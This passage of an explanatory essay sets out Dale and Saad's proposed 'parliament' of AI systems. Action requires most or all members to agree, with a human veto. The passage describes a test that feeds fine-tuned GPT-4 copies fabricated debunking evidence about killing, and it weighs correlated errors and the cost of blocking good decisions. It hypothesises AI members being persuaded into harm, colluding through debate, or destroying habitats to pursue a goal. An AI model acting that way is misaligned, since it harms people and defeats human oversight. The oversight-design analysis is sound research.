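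A developer could also reasonably ask for less evidence before allowing a change that adds a restriction than before allowing one that removes a restriction. Concluding that enslaved people have full moral status gives a system another reason not to harm someone, while concluding that the rule against killing is a mere heuristic removes such a reason. This distinction isn't completely reliable, because a system might also treat a newly recognized interest as a goal. For example, a system that concluded that the suffering of wild animals matters might try to prevent it by destroying their habitats.

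### A parliament of models

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of different AI systems instead of a single one. The group can act only if most or all of its members vote in favor. A misleading debunking argument that persuades one member may not persuade the others, so it should usually result in no action. Humans could keep a veto and replace members whose judgment proved poor.

They illustrate this with three copies of GPT-4. Developers would fine-tune one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. All three would see fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary process unconnected to moral truth. The models would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The design passes this test if at least one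 model votes no.

The protection depends on how independent the members' errors are. If each member has a 10% chance of approving a harmful act, and their errors are independent, all three will approve it only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in the underlying model leads all of them to approve, that figure rises to about 5.1%. Three copies of one model with different instructions have learned from the same text, so they probably share many flaws. Dale and Saad suggest that members could also differ in their design and training data, which should help more.

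Requiring agreement also blocks good decisions. If each member independently approves a worthwhile act 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, and ten will do so only 35% of the time. Debate might help members agree, but it could also spread a bad argument or let them collude. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach suits only situations where it is fairly safe to do nothing for a while, unlike combat or driving on a motorway.

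This system would still include suspect judgments. A member that holds one couldn't act on it alone, but under a unanimity rule that member could stop the others from acting against it. In a parliament from 1750, for example, a single defender of slavery could block a proposal to stop helping slave traders. Developers could require fewer votes for proposals that would only stop the system from harming someone, but they would first have to decide which beings that rule protects, and this is often the judgment in dispute.
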